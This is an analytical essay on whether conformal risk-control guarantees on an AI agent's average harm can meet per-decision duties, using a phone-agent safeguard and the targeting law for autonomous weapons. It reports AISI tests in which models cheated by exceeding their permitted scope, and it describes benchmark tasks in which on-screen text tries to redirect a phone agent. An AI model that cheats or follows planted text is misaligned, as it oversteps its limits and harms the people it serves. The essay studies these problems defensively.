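# Can statistical guarantees on an AI agent's average behaviour satisfy duties owed in each decision?

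## A rate over many decisions and a duty in each one

An AI agent chooses and carries out actions, whereas a simple chatbot only gives answers. An agent may send a payment, change a file, steer a vehicle or, inside a weapon, select a target. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Agents make mistakes, and one response from engineers is the statistical guarantee, a mathematical proof that an agent's average harm will stay below a level the user picks in advance.

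Many legal and moral duties apply to each decision separately. A surgeon owes proper care to each patient, so ninety-nine careful operations do not excuse a careless one. A commander must likewise judge each attack on its own facts. A user with a proof about an agent's average behaviour therefore still has to ask how far it helps satisfy the duty owed in the current decision. The answer depends on statistics, law and, in part, moral philosophy.

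### Loss, rate and expected value

A phone agent is a convenient example because its actions are small and easy to count. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for an agent that operates a smartphone on its owner's behalf. The agent proposes one tap, swipe or piece of typing at a time, and a second model gives each proposal a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise the safeguard holds the action back, and a third model recommends asking the owner to confirm, making the agent reconsider, or stopping. Holding back an action for a person or a further check is called referral. The designers worry about harms such as mistaken money transfers, accidentally granted permissions and leaks of private messages.

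Setting the threshold requires a number for how badly an action turned out, called the loss. In CORA the loss is 1 when the phone carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise, including when the safeguard refers a harmful proposal. A loss can also have degrees. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues scored a medical image model by the share of a tumour's pixels that it missed, which can range from 0 to 1.

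A rate is one count divided by another, so interpreting it requires knowing what each count includes. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counted a run as cheating when the model went outside the permitted scope or took an action the rules explicitly prohibited. It treats the results as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to find cheating may miss some cases. AISI counted whole runs, each made up of many actions, so a rate per action would be different.

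An expected value is an average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a loss that is either 0 or 1 the sum is short:

E[L] = 1 × P(harm) + 0 × P(no harm) = P(harm)

An expected loss of 0.01 is therefore a 1% chance of harm in a random decision. The user's ceiling on expected loss is called the risk budget, α, and Feng and colleagues guarantee that E[L] ≤ α. This is an average guarantee, which statisticians call marginal. It is a proven bound on the expected rate of harm or error over a population of decisions. The method behind it, conformal risk control, sets the agent's threshold using labelled past cases, on the assumption that future cases come from the same mix.

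If an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful decisions is 100. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95 out of 100 such batches. But errors often share a cause. If the only danger is a faulty software update that has a 1% chance of making all 10,000 decisions harmful, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. In either case, the owner can't use the rate to identify the harmful decisions in advance and stop them.

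A harm rate also depends on which actions are counted. Feng and colleagues say a budget of 0.01 means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula averages over all the actions the agent proposes and counts each referred action as zero. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions, carries out 2,000 and refers the rest, 100 harmful actions would satisfy the formula at 1%, even though 5% of the actions it carried out would be harmful. Small rates also add up over a task. An errand that takes 20 taps, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, has about an 18% chance of including at least one harmful tap.

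### Two kinds of assurance

A supplier might tell a customer that at most 1% of an agent's actions do harm, or that a particular action rests on a proper assessment. An engineer can support the first claim with labelled past cases and a theorem, but to support the second, somebody has to show what the agent or its user knew about that particular payment or target, what they checked, and why they went ahead.

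Either claim can be true without the other. An agent that sorts holiday photographs may never examine anything important and still do almost no harm, because its work offers few chances to do any. A specialist who sees only difficult patients may assess every one properly and still be wrong in one case out of ten.

People do confuse a rate over many decisions with a guarantee about each one. Conformal prediction, the parent method of conformal risk control, produces sets of possible answers that contain the right one at a chosen average rate. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point to applied papers that present this average as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty. They compare the error to an old misreading of confidence intervals, in which readers take the 95% that describes a procedure over many uses as a guarantee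 about the particular interval they are reading.

Some engineers also consider average guarantees inadequate, though for a different reason. *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing* (2026) calls standard average-case guarantees insufficient where reliability is critical, and aims to control risk even in the worst case, without assumptions about how the environment behaves. In its opening example, however, the risk it controls is an outage rate. A worst-case bound on a rate is a stronger guarantee about all the steps taken together, but it still doesn't establish anything about any single step.

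### What makes a duty per-decision

Some duties are about totals. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, set numerical limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. A country could run one dirty power station and stay within its limit by cutting emissions elsewhere. An aggregate figure is the right evidence for a duty of this kind.

A per-decision duty is one that a person must meet in each decision, whatever happens in the others. Each failure is a breach in itself, and good conduct in one case does not excuse a failure in another. The person affected can complain about her own case, and pointing out that 9,900 other people came to no harm does not answer her complaint.

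How much a per-decision duty demands depends on whether it concerns outcomes or care. Lawyers distinguish duties of result, which require a particular outcome (here, that the harm does not occur), from duties of conduct, which require the right care. The International Court of Justice explained the difference in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under a duty of conduct, a state acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them and still misses the objective. Under a duty of result, it acts wrongfully if it fails to achieve the required result.

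| What happened | Duty of conduct | Duty of result |
|---|---|---|
| Right care, no harm | Met | Met |
| Right care, harm | Met | Breached |
| Care lacking, no harm | Breached | Met |
| Care lacking, harm | Breached | Breached |

Medicine offers familiar examples of the second row. Hullman and colleagues imagine a doctor who examines a photograph of a patient's skin and correctly judges that, given the image, melanoma is the most likely diagnosis. The doctor's belief is rational on the information available, even though the patient turns out to have psoriasis. They add that it may be wise to follow up as if for melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is so much more harmful. An example of the third row is a gunner who fires at a building without checking who is inside. If the building happens to hold only enemy soldiers, the gunner has wrongfully injured nobody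 but has still failed in the duty to check.

A harm rate is a poor measure for that row. Suppose an agent skips a required check in 500 of its 10,000 decisions, and harm follows in five of them. The harm rate from this cause is only 0.05%, but the agent has breached its duty 500 times. A harm rate can also include decisions that breached no duty, because some harmful decisions will have followed proper care. Designers could redefine the loss so that it equals 1 whenever the agent acts without a proper assessment, whether or not harm follows. The average loss would then measure the rate of breaches, but a 1% bound would still allow about 100 breaches in 10,000 decisions.

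Duties of conduct also set a standard that depends on the circumstances. The United Nations court, quoting its earlier judgment on genocide, held that due diligence "calls for an assessment in concreto" of what is reasonable in the situation a state faces. It added that a required standard of conduct may also exist at a general level, depending on the overall character of the risk. Defenders of statistical guarantees can use this allowance.

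The court said the line between duties of conduct and duties of result is not necessarily "impermeable" and noted that some obligations have features of both. For example, a duty to adopt climate policies is a duty of result, but a state cannot discharge it with a policy that is incapable of achieving the goal. Some jurists would also treat more duties as duties of result. In an opinion at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in a discussion that touched on loss of life through a state's lack of diligence, Judge Cançado Trindade argued that the obligations at issue were to achieve a given result, not merely to act in a given manner, and warned that the outcome could otherwise be impunity. If that view governed an agent with a 1% harm rate, about 100 breaches would be expected in every 10,000 decisions.

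### Armed conflict as the main setting

The most explicit per-decision duties are in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It specifies what commanders must verify and weigh before an attack, and requires them to cancel the attack if it proves to be of a prohibited type. Much of this is a duty of conduct, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes continuing controversy over which precautions count as "feasible". The same question about averages and single cases arises in road traffic, policing and credit, where the rules are less explicit.

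The question matters now because of autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on new rules for them, and UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be binding. For now, a guarantee about such a weapon has to fit within existing law.

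### Three roles for a guarantee

Suppose an autonomous weapon is proven to mistakenly hit civilians in no more than 1% of its proposed strikes, on average. The boldest use of that 1% bound is to let it replace the assessment of each strike. The user would argue that a strike on a truck was lawful because the system had a proven error rate, so nobody needed to assess that strike further. This argument has some merit, because a duty of conduct does not demand certainty, and if running a reliable procedure is the best care anyone can take, it may be all the duty requires. The international court's allowance for general standards also supports the argument. But the court was discussing climate change, a risk that it called universal and to which every state contributes. The danger to the people around one truck depends on who is standing near it, and a rate drawn from other strikes contains no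 information about that.

A guarantee could instead serve as evidence within the assessment. An officer has more reason to trust the label "military vehicle" from a system that is wrong once in a hundred times than from one that is wrong once in five. The officer would still weigh the label against all the other evidence, such as a market beside the road or a report of refugees on the move.

Rates can also be evidence after the event. A committee at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign to advise the prosecutor on whether to investigate. It wrote that a finding that NATO made inadequate efforts to distinguish military from civilian targets should not necessarily focus only on one incident. If precautions had worked adequately in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures would not necessarily make the precautions "generally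 inadequate". Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* examined a single attack on a bridge, in which a train was hit. It concluded that NATO did not appear to have taken sufficient precautions to ensure the bridge was clear of civilian traffic before the first strike. It also objected that the pilot seemed to have understood the mission as destroying the bridge regardless of how many civilians were killed.

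These two judgments can both be right. A good overall record is evidence that a force's precautions are sound in general, but it cannot show that anyone checked for trains that day. The committee was also considering criminal liability, for which it required intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. An attack can breach the duty of care without meeting that standard, so the committee's remark gives little support for replacing the assessment of the case with a rate.

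The remaining possibility is to make the guarantee a condition for using the system. A driving licence works this way. People need one to drive, but no court would accept it as proof that the holder overtook carefully on a particular occasion. A defence ministry could refuse to field any weapon with a bound above 1% and still require an assessment before every strike. This is difficult in practice because much of an agent's appeal is its speed. If it acts faster than any person can review, then even with the guarantee as a condition of use, whoever deploys it must still find someone, or some other system, to make each assessment.

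## What the law of armed conflict requires before each attack

A commander's duties before an attack come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) bans disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. The United States and some other states never joined the treaty, but Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, reports general agreement that the proportionality rule is also customary law, which binds them too.

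Under the Protocol, any act of violence against the enemy counts as an attack, even one by the defending side. This includes both a bombing raid planned for weeks and a soldier returning fire. Gillard stresses that the same rules apply to both. How much information the attacker can reasonably be expected to have varies, as do the precautions that are practical.

### Verifying the target and choosing the means

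Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An object qualifies only if it meets two conditions: it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which meets the first condition only while the army is using it that way. For the second condition, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, where it is unclear whether destroying it would hamper the enemy at all.

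Commanders have to rely on information from all sources reasonably available to them, and keep it current until the attack is launched and, where feasible, afterwards. Gillard lists many things planners should try to find out, including where civilians live and how they move by day and by night, how the weapon's warhead and fuse behave, what nearby buildings are made of, and what happens to a hospital if the power fails. Verification also continues after the commander is sure enough to attack lawfully. Schmitt and Schauss argue that while any doubt beyond mere speculation remains, the attacker must use whatever feasible means would help resolve it, such as a drone's sensors or a second intelligence source.

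The planners must then choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. This duty applies even when the attack is already proportionate. If a smaller bomb would destroy the target and spare the house next door, the attacker must use the smaller bomb where feasible. A crew can also change the angle of attack or follow a moving vehicle until it is clear of other people. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one likely to put civilians in least danger.

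### What "feasible" means

The Protocol does not define "feasible". The usual definition, from a 1980 weapons convention, covers precautions that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Schmitt and Schauss trace how states arrived at this standard. A 1956 ICRC draft would have required "all possible precautions". Government experts later objected that absolute duties were unworkable in war and suggested "reasonable" precautions. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol preferred "feasible", partly because some found "reasonable" too subjective.

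For this judgment, the British military manual lists the urgency of the situation, the accuracy of the available weapons, the weather, the proximity of civilians and the risk to the attacker's own troops. Writers disagree about the last factor. Some hold that a precaution stops being feasible as soon as it adds any risk to the attacking force. Schmitt and Schauss call this position extreme. They argue that a precaution is infeasible only when its military disadvantage is excessive compared with the civilian harm at stake, after the attacker weights each by its probability. On this view, soldiers may have to accept some additional danger.

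For autonomous weapons, feasibility also governs the decision to use the weapon at all. The ICRC rejects the argument that intervention was not feasible because the weapon struck too fast. Precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon still count, so the rules may require the attacker to choose a slower weapon that a person can stop. A technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions.

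### Weighing expected harm against anticipated advantage

Even after taking every feasible precaution, the attacker must not proceed if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This requires a forecast of the harm. Gillard includes harm that is reasonably foreseeable and would not occur without the attack, even if the attack causes it indirectly. For example, bombing a power station can shut down a water purification plant and make people ill. Deaths among civilians whom the enemy uses as involuntary human shields also count. Gillard excludes the deaths of prisoners whom the enemy would execute in revenge, because the physical effects of the attack do not cause them.

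The advantage must be military, which excludes political gains and lower morale among the enemy's civilians. The advantage must also be more than a hope, and the attacker has to consider how likely it is to occur.

Lawyers disagree about whether to discount civilian harm in the same way. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, thought that harm either is expected, and then counts in full, or is speculative and does not count. A minority would weigh harm by its probability. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority, and treat an attack as unlawful when

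sum of (weight of each civilian harm × its probability) is excessive relative to (value of the military effect × its probability)

They offer this as a way of thinking and warn against using it for arithmetic, but a simple case shows the difference. If an attack has a 10% chance of killing 20 civilians, and every life has equal weight, the minority would count two civilian deaths, while the majority would count either 20 or none, depending on whether a 10% chance makes the deaths "expected". On the minority view, probabilities are part of the legal assessment, but the relevant probability is the one for the people near this particular target.

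Harm must be more than slightly greater than the advantage to be "excessive". Schmitt and Schauss require a "significant imbalance" between the two, judged by what a reasonable attacker would conclude in the same or similar circumstances. They cite the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment in *Galić* for this standard, which is often called the reasonable commander standard. An honest commander could fail it by ignoring an available report about a crowded shelter.

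The law judges proportionality on what the attacker "expected" and "anticipated" because a commander has to decide before the outcome is known. If a bomb hits an ammunition store and sets off explosives that nobody could have known were under the next house, the deaths there do not make the attack disproportionate. Bombing a full café to kill one courier is still unlawful if the bomb fails to explode. Results still matter for later decisions. Gillard wants armed forces to hold "lessons learned" reviews after attacks and to include past practice in the information they use. After three similar strikes have killed people in neighbouring flats, a planner can hardly call the same harm unforeseeable in the fourth.

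### Warning civilians and calling off an attack

Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". The negotiators chose that wording over "when circumstances permit" to indicate that a warning is normally possible. The main exception is for attacks that rely on surprise, because a warning may let the target escape or give the enemy time to prepare its air defences. Schmitt and Schauss do not accept that any loss of surprise is enough, since that would leave little of the rule. Militaries have mostly warned when doing so put them at little disadvantage, for example by dropping leaflets before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or by telephoning people in a targeted building, which cannot be moved before the attack. The warning must also be effective, and a leaflet is of limited use where few people can read.

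An attacker must also cancel or suspend a strike once it is "apparent" that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to verify and weigh falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the clause on cancellation does not specify who must act. Switzerland once declared that the precautions in Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion level or above, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. Gillard sees no reason for any minimum rank. She thinks the duty to cancel binds everyone who can see that the attack would break the rule while there is still time to stop it, including a pilot who had no part in the planning. Britain limits the duty to people with the authority and practical possibility to act. In a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker similarly said that the duty to take precautions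 in general binds those with the authority and practical capability to take them, whatever their level of command. The speaker added that this duty usually lasts until the attack is carried out, and sometimes continues during it.

A pilot does not have to repeat the planners' assessment if the facts have not changed. The pilot must cancel or suspend the attack when something new, such as a crowd in the target's courtyard, makes a violation apparent. Gillard reads "apparent" as a high threshold, because aircrew often do not know how much military advantage headquarters expects. If the violation is not clear enough to meet that threshold, the pilot should report the crowd so that someone with more complete information can reconsider the attack. A senior officer's approval does not make a disproportionate attack lawful.

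An autonomous weapon may have nobody who can cancel an attack as a pilot could. The ICRC considers that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues. It wants designers to let a person monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its purpose.

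### What counts as one attack

All these duties apply to "an attack", but it is not obvious how many attacks an autonomous weapon makes if it can strike ten times in one activation. If the whole activation counted as a single attack, the duties would apply to the strikes in total rather than to each one, and the user could weigh the civilian harm from one bad strike against the military advantage from nine good ones.

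In the ICRC's view, each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object is a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and that no human chooses the target after activation, so the assessments have to come first. The amended treaty protocol on landmines also applies several rules about attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when it later explodes. The ICRC acknowledges that others take different views, and its position paper does not bind states. Its argument also depends on the premise that only humans can make the legal assessments. Anyone who thinks software could perform the analysis in Article 57 has less reason to require that every assessment be made before activation.

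The ICRC reads the law as requiring the user to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with it, whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is more plausibly read as a rule against activating a weapon when an unlawful strike is reasonably foreseeable than as a literal demand for certainty. The literal reading would rule out every autonomous weapon, because every sensor is occasionally wrong. The ICRC also refers elsewhere to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and to predicting effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", and it tells users to consider the risk of malfunction. It remains unclear how small a risk of error must be before it no longer counts as foreseeable, and much of the later argument over tested error rates depends on that threshold.

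The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets military troop carriers. If civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, activating it is an indiscriminate attack, even if most of the strikes would hit troop carriers.

There is a separate dispute about how widely to look when valuing the military advantage. Ten states made almost the same declaration when they ratified the Protocol: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Spain, France, Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. They said that the relevant advantage is the one anticipated from "the attack considered as a whole and not only from isolated parts". The United States and Israel have made similar statements. The declarations address the difficulty that the advantage of one attack can depend on other operations. In 1944, for example, the Allies bombed the Pas de Calais to draw German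 attention away from the planned landings in Normandy, and those raids make little military sense unless the landings are taken into account.

Under Gillard's test, a strike is judged on its own unless its advantage depends on other acts, in which case both harm and advantage are judged across the whole operation. Each strike must still comply with the other rules, such as the ban on attacking civilian objects. The ICRC adds that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so a government cannot count victory in the war as the advantage of bombing one bridge.

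Gillard and the ICRC apply the idea differently. In an operation against an air-defence network with three radars, two in empty fields and one beside a clinic, Gillard would compare the total harm from all the strikes with their total advantage. The ICRC would assess each strike separately, but value each radar by what its loss contributes to the operation. If destroying the two radars in the fields already blinds the network, striking the one beside the clinic adds little advantage and a lot of harm. A commander using the ICRC's method would see this, but one comparing totals could miss it. The ICRC's method fits better with a duty that applies to each attack, though even on Gillard's approach the rules on precautions would give the commander a strong reason not to strike the radar beside the clinic.

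Neither approach lets an attacker pool unrelated strikes. A trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal once suggested that a series of attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together be unlawful. Gillard finds little support for this, and thinks repeated high losses are better evidence of poor precautions than of disproportion. If prosecutors cannot add up unrelated attacks to prove disproportion, it is hard to see why an attacker could average losses across them to disprove it.

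### How much doubt is too much

Often the attacker can't be sure what the target is. Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) extends a similar presumption to houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally have a civilian use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Not every doubt can be enough, since few attacks would then be lawful. Britain's manual refers to "substantial doubt" and adds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The ICRC's study of customary law calls for assessing carefully whether there are sufficient indications to attack, and warns against automatically attacking anyone who looks dubious.

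Schmitt and Schauss argue that the law contains no single fixed threshold of certainty. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They would allow an attack on a doubtful target when

value of the military effect × its probability > weight of the harm from a mistake × its probability

The probability on the left combines the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the strike destroys the target, and how closely the target's loss is tied to the wider effect the attacker wants. For example, an insurgent leader's death may matter little if a capable deputy takes over the next day. The probability on the right combines the chance of misidentification with the chance that the strike kills whoever is there.

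A simplified case shows how the threshold moves. Suppose that the strike is equally lethal whoever the person is, and that the death of a real fighter is certain to bring the desired effect. Let p be the probability that the identification is right, G the military gain and H the weight of wrongly killing a civilian. The condition becomes

G × p > H × (1 − p), or p > H / (H + G)

The attacker must be more than 80% sure if a mistaken killing weighs four times as much as the gain, more than 50% sure if the two weigh the same, and more than 20% sure if the gain weighs four times as much.

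Schmitt and Schauss do not want commanders to calculate like this, and they decline to set any threshold. But their framework would permit a strike in the 20% case, where the person is probably a civilian, and that is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. The only floor they clearly identify is that the evidence must be more than speculation. The legal scholar Adil Haque sets a higher one. For Haque, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are protected, and the required certainty rises from there as the target's military value falls. Schmitt and Schauss reject this approach because they think it brings in ideas from outside the law, but Haque's floor fits the wording of Article 50(1) better.

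On either account, the required certainty varies from case to case. If an autonomous weapon struck whenever its software was 95% confident, that threshold would be stricter than necessary for a missile launcher about to fire, and might be too lax for a man who may be a clerk for insurgents.

### A loitering weapon near a road

An invented case illustrates the rules. A commander plans an air raid for 15:00 and wants to weaken the enemy's radar cover first. At 14:00 an operator launches a loitering weapon, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find something that matches a stored target profile, then dives into it. The profile describes the shape and radio emissions of one type of military radar vehicle. Three such vehicles are moving around the search area, which measures five kilometres by three and has a main road running through it. The weapon will search for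 up to 40 minutes and can strike only once. At launch, nobody knows which vehicle it will hit, where, or when.

| Duty | What the commander must assess at activation | What may change before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Whether anything civilian in the area could match the profile | A civilian vehicle with similar equipment arrives |
| Choose means | Whether another weapon or a smaller search area would spare civilians | A drone with a live camera becomes available |
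| Weigh | Who may be near each vehicle, and how much its loss would help the raid | Traffic builds up, or headquarters postpones the raid |
| Warn | Whether a warning would clear the road without alerting the radar crews | People return after the warning |
| Cancel | Whether someone can watch the area and stop the weapon | The radio link fails |

Verification is the easier part here. Military radars are military objectives by nature, so their status is unlikely to change in 40 minutes. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets of this kind. The strikes also support the raid, so the commander may value each radar by what its loss would contribute to the raid.

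The road is a harder case. Suppose one radar vehicle is parked beside it and one car passes each minute, spending six seconds within range of the blast. A strike at a random moment has a one-in-ten chance of catching a car. The commander might reasonably judge that risk proportionate to the value of the radar. But an operator with a live camera could wait a few seconds for a gap in the traffic and avoid nearly all of that risk. If a weapon with such a camera is available and waiting would not spoil the attack, the duty to take feasible precautions points to using it, even though the autonomous strike would pass the proportionality test.

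Suppose that at 14:20 an accident blocks the road and a bus with 40 passengers stops next to the radar. If the operator can see the bus and recall the weapon, and the harm would plainly be excessive, the operator must call off the attack. If nobody can see the bus, the commander's duty applies to the assessment made at 14:00, which had to allow for a traffic jam because jams are foreseeable on main roads. The commander could have excluded a strip of land on each side of the road, shortened the search or waited until the road was closed. The ICRC recommends limits like these on area, duration, number of strikes and the presence of civilians. Each limit reduces the number of possible strikes that a commander has to justify in advance.

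The advantage can also change. If headquarters cancels the raid at 14:10, destroying a radar may be worth much less, while the danger to people on the road stays the same. A strike that was proportionate at launch may no longer be, and the weapon's sensors would not detect the change because the radar vehicle still has the same shape and gives off the same signal.

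## How conformal risk control bounds an agent's average harm

The designers of the loitering weapon near the road had to decide how closely an object must match the target profile before the weapon dives at it. The designers of a phone agent similarly have to decide how risky a tap must look before the agent stops and asks. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed for prediction models in general, sets such a threshold from past cases, and a theorem gives an upper bound on the expected harm.

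### Setting the threshold

As in CORA, the phone safeguard, the agent carries out an action if its risk score is at or below a threshold, τ, and refers it otherwise. The loss from one proposed action therefore depends on τ:

L(τ) = 1 if the action is harmful and its score is at most τ, and 0 otherwise

Raising τ lets more actions run, which can change an action's loss from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. The theorem depends on this property, called monotonicity.

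Engineers next collect a calibration set of n past proposals and label each one harmful or harmless. They need labels even for actions that a cautious agent would have referred, because they have to know what would have happened if those actions had run. For any candidate threshold, they can then add up the losses in the calibration set and work out a corrected average:

(sum of losses + 1) / (n + 1)

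The engineers add the extra 1 for the next action, which nobody has labelled yet, as if it were certain to do harm. They pick the highest threshold that keeps the corrected average at or below the risk budget, α. If no threshold does, the agent refers everything.

Suppose a team has 199 labelled proposals, 12 of them harmful, and a 2% limit on average harm. The four lowest risk scores among the harmful proposals are 0.31, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.58.

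| Threshold | Harmful actions that would have run | Corrected average | Within the 2% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 2/200 = 1.0% | Yes |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3/200 = 1.5% | Yes |
| 0.57 | 3 | 4/200 = 2.0% | Yes |
| 0.60 | 4 | 5/200 = 2.5% | No |

The threshold is therefore just below 0.58. The 187 harmless proposals affect it only by making n larger. If the risk model wrongly gives many of them high scores, the agent will ask its owner needless questions, but the bound on harm will still hold.

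### Why the bound holds

The theorem guarantees that the expected loss on the next action is at most α if the loss is monotone and has a known maximum, the most cautious setting keeps the loss at or below α (referring everything has a loss of 0), and the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable. The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size and a risk model of any quality.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) informally describes exchangeability as the idea that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. So are cases drawn at random from a fixed pile without replacement, although they are not independent, since each draw changes what is left. A year's log of phone actions in date order is not exchangeable if apps grew riskier during the year, because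 harmful cases would then be more common towards the end.

The proof imagines that somebody has already labelled the next action too, which makes n + 1 labelled cases.

1. Set a threshold τ* using all n + 1 cases, as the highest one at which their plain average loss is at most α. This threshold depends on which cases are in the collection but not on their order.
2. By exchangeability, the next action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Its expected loss at τ* is therefore the average loss of the whole collection, which is at most α.
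3. The engineers do not have the last label, so they assume the worst about it. Their real threshold can therefore only be as strict as τ* or stricter.
4. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

Feng and colleagues' paper on CORA gives a shorter proof that applies the exchangeability step directly to the real threshold. That doesn't quite work, because the real threshold depends on the first n cases but not on the last one. The paper's conclusion is still correct, since the longer argument proves it.

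The rule is also not much stricter than the bound requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) when cases are independent and their losses change smoothly enough with the threshold. The gap below α can still matter when the calibration set is small, and Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, found a way to reduce it. In an image-labelling test with 50 calibration cases and a 15% limit on average error, their correction raised the average error from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average number of labels per answer from 10.77 to 8.92. For an agent, the same correction would mean fewer referrals and slightly more harm, under the same bound.

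### How many labelled cases it takes

With 1,075 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the number of harmful actions that would have run, k, must satisfy (k + 1)/1,076 ≤ 0.05, so k can be at most 52. Smaller budgets are much harder to meet because the extra 1 takes up a larger share of them. With n calibration cases, the corrected average is 1/(n + 1) even if no harmful action would have run, so the budget cannot be smaller than that.

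| Risk budget | Smallest usable calibration set | Harmful executed actions allowed with 1,075 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 52 |
| 1% | 99 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | No threshold qualifies |

A user who accepts at most one harmful action in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 labelled cases before the agent may take any potentially harmful action without referring it. With exactly 9,999 cases, the threshold must be below the score of every harmful case in the set. The user needs 19,999 cases to allow one harmful case through in calibration.

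This requirement is hard to meet for rare kinds of action. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) applied the method separately to each kind of field that an agent fills in when it uses a tool. Depending on the language model, they had between 145 and 531 calibration examples of target fields, such as the recipient of a payment, which was enough for a 1% budget. They had at most 22 examples of credentials, such as passwords. The smallest budget they could certify for credentials averaged 6.7% for the model with the most examples and 63.6% for the model with the fewest.

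The count n can also overstate how much independent evidence there is, because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, several fields from one episode may be correlated. Taps can be correlated too. If a phone agent misreads an errand at the start, the next ten taps may all be wrong for the same reason. Feng and colleagues respond by keeping all the steps of an episode together when they divide their data into training, calibration and test sets. This prevents near-copies from appearing in more than one set, but it does not make the taps within an episode independent.

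Another option is to treat the whole task as one case. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) sets its threshold from completed runs of an agent, using audited labels for the steps inside each run. A bound on harmful errands is more useful to an owner than a bound on harmful taps, but it needs more data. If an errand takes 20 taps, 1,075 taps give only about 53 errands, and the smallest possible budget rises to 1/54, or about 1.9%.

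### What happened on the phone

The risk model in CORA, which Feng and colleagues call the Guardian, is a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model with a small added component that outputs the score. Its inputs are the owner's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the exact action the agent proposes, so it can score a tap on "Cancel" differently from a tap on "Confirm Transfer" on the same payment screen. The designers fix the owner's goal at the start and treat any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. Removing this protection made the scores less reliable, so calibration lowered the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378, and the system referred actions at much lower scores.

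To test the system, the team wrote Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks across 29 apps and 150 harmless ones. In a third of the harmful tasks, the owner asks for something wrong, such as stealing private data. In another third, text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent makes a dangerous mistake while pursuing an innocent goal. The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard, on the harmful tasks.

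| Measure | AutoGLM | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful executed steps, as a share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Steps executed | 44.44% | 79.80% |
| Harmful share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| Intervention F1 | 39.56% | 85.29% |

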